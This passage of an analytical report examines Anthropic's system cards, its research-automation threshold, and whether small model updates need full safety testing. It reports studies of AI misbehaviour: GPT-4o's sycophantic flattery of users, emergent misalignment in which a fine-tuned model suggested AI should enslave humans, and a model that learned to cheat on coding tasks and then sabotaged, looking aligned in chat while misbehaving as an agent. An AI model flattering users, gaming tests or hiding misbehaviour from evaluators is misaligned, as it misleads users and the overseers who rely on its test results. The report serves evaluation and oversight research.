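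The dispute is over the RSP threshold for research automation, which a company can reach if AI doubles the pace of its AI research. Mowshowitz quotes the Mythos 5.2 card, in which Anthropic wrote that it believed its use of the model was not doubling its overall pace of AI research. He reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic repeated the calculation 100 times and got a result of 2 or higher in 32 of them.

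According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic stated in the amended S-1 the next day that it had met the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch story about an updated S-1, reported instead that Anthropic thought it might reach the threshold soon but had not found that any current model exceeded it. The two accounts may describe the same amendment.

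Anthropic's explanation in the filing depends on the policy's wording, under which the threshold applies if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" a certain acceleration. Anthropic wrote that it had based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Both statements can therefore be true, since Anthropic could believe that Mythos 5.2 had not doubled the pace of research and still expect a later model to do so. But the policy covers both cases, and a customer who read only the sentence in the card would reasonably conclude that Anthropic had not met the threshold. Anthropic may have made its decision overnight, but it was more likely already reviewing the question when it published the card, and a sentence about that review would have prevented the confusion.

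Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic had already met the threshold with its current models. His argument from the interval is strong. The upper limit was 2.28, and about a third of the repeated calculations gave 2 or more, so Anthropic could say that the true figure was probably below 2, but it could not rule out a doubling. It wrote only that it "believe[d]" this, which readers could easily mistake for a firm finding. The contribution of AI could also be smaller than 1.88 suggests, if part of the faster progress came from extra computing power or staff.

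Mowshowitz also cites a report from a few days before the release, in which METR estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times and possibly as high as 3. This is useful outside support, but he notes that the estimate refers to a newer internal model, which he considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in capability. METR separately tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and thought it probably couldn't fully automate Anthropic's AI research. Anthropic included METR's conclusions in the card, which is a clear improvement on 2024, when it named METR as a tester without giving its findings, but the conclusions don't answer the question about doubling.

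Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (2026) reported that Anthropic also deliberately held some of the released model's research abilities to the level of Opus 5.5 during training, because those abilities could directly speed up AI development. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that Anthropic did this to stay below the threshold. Even if he is right, such a limit is a sensible precaution for a model that many outside organizations will use. It is weaker evidence about the pace of research inside Anthropic, where staff may work with stronger models.

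A system card may be a poor place to address this question, because a card covers one model and the threshold depends partly on the whole company's progress. On November 5, four days before the release, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a separate report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of AI progress at the company and where the company stood against its RSP, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with METR that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He also accepted that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them, saying the missing details could help competitors go faster.

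## Whether small updates change a model enough to need full testing

When Anthropic has published a short document or run fewer tests, it has usually argued that the new model is close to one it had already examined. That argument depends on the assumption that small updates have small effects. Since 2025, researchers have tested this assumption on several companies' models, and OpenAI has tested it unintentionally.

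### The case for lighter documentation

An update normally starts from an existing model and keeps most of its knowledge and behavior. Opus 4.1 scored about the same as Opus 4 on most of the tests Anthropic published, so full testing would mainly have confirmed old results.

A new model's dangerous abilities add less risk if Anthropic has already tested a stronger model. The weaker model is unlikely to be able to do anything the stronger one can't, and a criminal with access to both would use the stronger one.

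Expert testing is also scarce because few specialists can judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a weapon, and they may need days for each model. A biosecurity expert who spends time on a small model such as Haiku 5.5 has less time for the frontier model, where a mistake would do more harm.

A short document can also be easier to use. A customer deciding whether to switch from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 wants to know what changed, and can find that faster in a short document with both models' scores side by side than in two long system cards.

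These are good reasons, but they don't justify every shortcut. The shortage of experts is a reason to skip a trial with participants, but not an automated test, which takes little effort to rerun once it exists. A developer can leave out background for the customer's convenience but should still report results. It could run every automated test on an update and report the scores for both versions in a two-page table.

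### The case against it

A limit on a model's capabilities is weak evidence of how it will behave. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, measured how a model's agreement changes when the user ends a question with "right?" instead of asking neutrally. In one version of the test, agreement fell by 32 points for Claude Fable 5 but by only 15 for Claude Opus 5, although the two had almost the same score on Anthropic's capability index. The larger drop isn't necessarily better, because an ideal model would ignore the word.

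Outsiders also can't check a claim that two models are "similar" if the developer publishes neither the scores nor the test. The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades AI companies on what they disclose, including the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat a company's tests of its safety measures. Anthropic got no point for this in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the index's assessment of Claude 4. Customers had no way to check Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.1 resisted prompt injection about as well as Opus 4.

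Even an honest finding of "no change" can be misleading. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that two tests of an unchanged model will give slightly different results, because models answer differently each time and the AI judges scoring them make mistakes. It recommends measuring this noise first, by comparing two samples from the same model. A tester who then finds no change should state how large a change the test could have missed. Readers could not work this out from Anthropic's one-word comparisons in the Opus 4.1 addendum.

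### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

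According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

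OpenAI had not skipped its usual checks before the release:

- Its automated tests of behavior generally looked good, but no test that counted toward the launch decision measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Its safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, and it used its tests for deception and made-up facts mostly to track progress.
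- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

The update had no system card, because OpenAI described its safety testing in cards only for "big new launches". A card would probably not have helped much, since it would have reported the same reassuring results at greater length. OpenAI needed a test of the right trait, or more trust in its own testers. The testers' warning is also relevant to the argument about scarce experts, because an experienced person can notice an odd change in personality by talking to a model for a while, which takes much less effort than a weapons trial.

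OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative. It added sycophancy tests to its release checks and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also said that it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, which in effect promises customers a short addendum for small updates, though not a system card.

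The incident doesn't prove that most small updates are risky. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and described withdrawing only this one. But without a sycophancy test, it had limited ways to tell whether the others had made the model slightly more sycophantic.

### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have also changed models on purpose to see how far the effects spread. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. According to the publisher's summary, reproduced in Mew's *AIs behaving badly*, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley's team called this effect "emergent misalignment".

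The effect seems to depend on what the training examples imply about the author's intentions. Kaplan notes that the same insecure code had little effect when the examples presented it as being for educational use.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the result in GPT-4o and extended it to bad advice on other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is a problem because developers are more likely to miss subtle errors when they clean their training data.

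Other models changed much less. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), training the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code led to misaligned answers only 2.1% or 4.8% of the time, depending on the prompt format. Training it on secure code had almost no effect. A 2025 study by Dickson, which Kaplan summarizes, found an average rate of 0.68% across nine open models, compared with 0.07% for the same models without the training.

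These experiments show that a narrow change can affect a model's behavior more widely, but not how often this happens in practice, because no responsible developer would knowingly train a model to write insecure code. A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues came closer to ordinary training. Kaplan reports that their model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then showed misaligned behavior on six other tests, including one for sabotage. Safety training with chat prompts then made it look aligned in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

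That last result suggests that a reduced test set could miss some problems. If an update made a model worse mainly in agent work, refusal scores like those in the Opus 4.1 addendum might not show it.

Kaplan's own follow-up experiment is the most useful one for judging updates. He fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied the share of harmful advice from none to all. Llama 3.1 8B behaved worse as the share grew. Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, seemed unaffected when three quarters of the advice was harmful and showed a change only at 90%. But a few hundred tokens of reasoning had hidden most of the change. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same trained model got steadily worse as the harmful share grew, as Llama had.

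A developer that tests an update only with reasoning switched on could therefore approve a model that behaves worse for customers who turn reasoning off to save money. In a preliminary run, Kaplan also found that the combined score for seven traits did not change, although two of the traits clearly did. His models were far smaller than Claude, and he caused the changes deliberately, so the exact figures may not apply to Claude. Still, testing both settings and publishing a separate score for each trait would take little effort.

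### Successive versions of real models

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 harmful prompts, half of them with images, to two generations of models from four companies. Human raters judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to fewer than 3% of the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 19% to 20%. The newer model also refused outright less often. Each was still the safest model in its generation.

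The increase is large, but the study can't show which update caused it, because Anthropic released two or three other versions of Sonnet in between. (The number is uncertain because the study lists the older model only as "Claude 3.5", which could mean either snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.) The raters also changed between the two rounds, though the main statistical analysis allowed for differences between raters. The study's summary gives Claude's overall increase as 10%, but its own rates imply a rise of at least 16 percentage points.

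Google's Gemini models became more sycophantic in generation 2.5 and less so in 3.0. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for generation 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. The increase in 2.5 was statistically significant but small, and it was concentrated in certain categories and model variants. Customers therefore can't assume that a newer model behaves at least as well as the last one.

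A model can change without getting a new name. OpenAI offers developers aliases, which are names it can point at updated versions of a model. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested the alias gpt-5-chat-latest in October 2025 and compared the results with another project's tests from August. Both times, a second AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In August, GPT-5 encouraged such ideas or otherwise behaved badly about ten times as much as it behaved well, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed.

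This comparison covers only 14 opening prompts, and different people ran the two sets of tests. But the same comparison for GPT-4o's alias showed little change, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain the reversal. The two aliases support both sides of the argument, because one model stayed about the same for two months while the other changed completely, and only testing could show which had changed.

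Less dramatic changes can still break a customer's software. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual test of several Claude models, found that code for databases and logins stayed reliable across versions, but structured data often did not. In one task, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python. A system card can't cover every detail like this, so customers with strict format requirements have to run their own tests before they switch.

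### How small changes add up

Suppose that a developer tests each version of a model on 1,000 harmful prompts and that the first version fails on 2% of them. The next version fails on 2.8%. The usual 95% margin of error for the difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, with n prompts each, is

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here, that comes to 1.3 percentage points. The rise of 0.8 points is smaller, so the developer can truthfully report that it found no significant difference. The table shows what happens if the same rise occurs five times. The numbers are invented and given in percentage points, and for simplicity the measured rates equal the true ones.

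| Version | Failure rate | Rise over previous version (margin of error) | Rise over first version (margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 2.8% | 0.8 (1.3) | 0.8 (1.3) |
| Update 2 | 3.6% | 0.8 (1.5) | 1.6 (1.4) |
| Update 3 | 4.4% | 0.8 (1.7) | 2.4 (1.5) |
| Update 4 | 5.2% | 0.8 (1.9) | 3.2 (1.6) |
| Update 5 | 6.0% | 0.8 (2.0) | 4.0 (1.7) |

The failure rate has tripled, but no comparison between consecutive versions shows a significant change. Comparing each update with the first version has a somewhat better than even chance of detecting the increase at the second update and is almost certain to detect it by the fifth.

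More prompts would also help. The developer would need about 5,700 per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the first rise. It could use fewer if it gave both versions the same prompts and compared their answers to each one, as Kaplan also does.

Developers often change their tests between versions, so they have to retest the first version to make a fair comparison. Anthropic retested Opus 4 for the Opus 4.1 addendum, and it could also retest an older model and add a column to the table. Outsiders can run such comparisons only until Anthropic retires the old model. According to Stanford CRFM, Anthropic promises customers at least six months' notice before it does so.

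Before 2026, the RSP's fixed baseline guarded against this problem only for catastrophic risk, not for ordinary behavior such as refusals or flattery.

### Changes to Claude outside the cards

Anthropic has also changed what customers get from Claude without releasing a new public model. Some of these changes have a much fuller public record than others.

**Claude Gov.** In June 2025, Anthropic announced custom models for US national security agencies, which were already using them (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Anthropic wrote in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* that the models "refuse less" when they handle classified information and had been through "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models. It gave no test results, and no public card for these models is known. Anthropic changed how often the models refuse, which a card normally measures. The company had obvious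 reasons for secrecy about classified work, but it could probably have published results for ordinary harmful requests without revealing anything sensitive.

In August 2025, more than two months after publishing the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic was preparing to expand Sonnet 4's context window from 200,000 tokens to a million. It is unclear whether Anthropic published safety results for inputs of the new length. Such results would have been useful because a longer document has more room for hidden instructions and because, as with Claude 2.1, a model can accept a long text without using it well.

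**System prompts and safeguards.** Stanford CRFM quotes an Anthropic page on election integrity, where the company wrote that it had added Claude's knowledge cutoff date to its app's system prompt, a small change that is easy to explain in a sentence. A safeguard can have a larger effect. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 answered 98.43% of harmful requests harmlessly without its ASL-3 safeguards and 98.76% with them, so the safeguards removed about a fifth of the failures without any change to the model. If Anthropic loosened them, the 98.76% figure would no longer apply. Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card when it replaced a safeguard two days after launch, which is a good precedent, but it is unclear how consistently it has done this for other changes.

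Anthropic keeps a dated list of changes for developers. Stanford CRFM quotes the entry from February 24, 2025, in which Anthropic announced in one sentence that Claude 3.5 Haiku could now analyze images. The entry has no safety results.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Anthropic full marks for this kind of record, with one point for its list of changes and one for its rules on versions. Amazon does not publicly disclose such rules for its Nova models, according to the index. The index's team prepared Anthropic's entry, while most of the companies the team had also assessed the year before wrote their own. But a company can earn the point for a list of changes by recording features, fixes and performance gains, without reporting whether an update made the model less safe.

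Under Anthropic's version rules, a dated snapshot is supposed to be identical on every platform and never change. An alias moves to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release. A company that used an alias for the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet could therefore have received the October model, with its different refusal behavior, without changing its code.

### The faults of August 2025

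Even a fixed model snapshot can behave differently if the company changes the systems that run it. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in these systems.

| Fault | Models affected | Period | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for the million-token context window | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to mid-September | Worse answers; 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
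| A faulty setting corrupted the output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28 for Opus, to September 2 for Sonnet | For example, Thai characters in English answers |
| A compiler bug sometimes left out the most probable next word | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Late August to September 4 for Haiku, September 12 for Opus 3 | Worse choice of words |

The first fault shows that extending a model's context window can involve more than raising a limit. Customers got worse answers to short requests only because servers with a different setup handled them.

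The quality of Sonnet 4's answers also depended on where a customer bought access, even though Anthropic, Amazon and Google all served the same snapshot. The routing fault affected up to 16% of requests on Anthropic's own service, up to 0.18% on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

Anthropic's tests missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic admitted it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations", and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users were complaining about. It has since developed more sensitive tests, and it planned to run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use.

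Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of status updates, reported on September 12 that the company had found the causes. Anthropic published the postmortem five days later. A postmortem was the right document because a system card could not have described faults that appeared after release. This one is unusually detailed. For instance, researchers who tested Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's own service at the end of August can see that they should probably repeat their work. Anthropic did not report whether the faults also affected refusals or other safety behavior.

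Other evidence of change within a fixed version is harder to interpret. In *Test Before You Deploy*, database code from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change in Anthropic's systems, but a single failure could also be chance. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) has stronger evidence from a fixed version of a hosted model, which began refusing two questions about veterinary care between June and August. Over the same period, one measure of bias halved while a related one stayed exactly the same. Researchers who rely on fixed versions should therefore record the date of each test and the model's name.

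### Which omissions matter

An omitted result matters if a plausible value for it would change what a user or regulator does. By that standard, several gaps in Anthropic's documentation matter.

| What was missing | Who might have decided differently | Possible decision |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection rates for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4.1 | A company whose agent reads email or web pages | Require a person to approve each action |
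| Weapons and hacking scores for both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A regulator or government tester | Examine the next upgrade sooner |
| Image safety results for Claude 3.5 Haiku | A company that accepts pictures from the public | Filter images first, or use another model |
| Refusal results for Claude Gov | An agency or a legislator who oversees one | Limit the tasks that staff may give the model |

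The missing safety results for a million-token window would belong on this list if Anthropic never published them, because a law firm that saw them might split its documents into shorter pieces.

Other omissions are minor. Few people would choose a different model because an addendum left out the training data description, a general-knowledge score that had barely moved, or another chapter on model welfare. The same goes for an outdated list of cards or a spelling mistake. The exact day a card appeared was also minor until California set a legal deadline.
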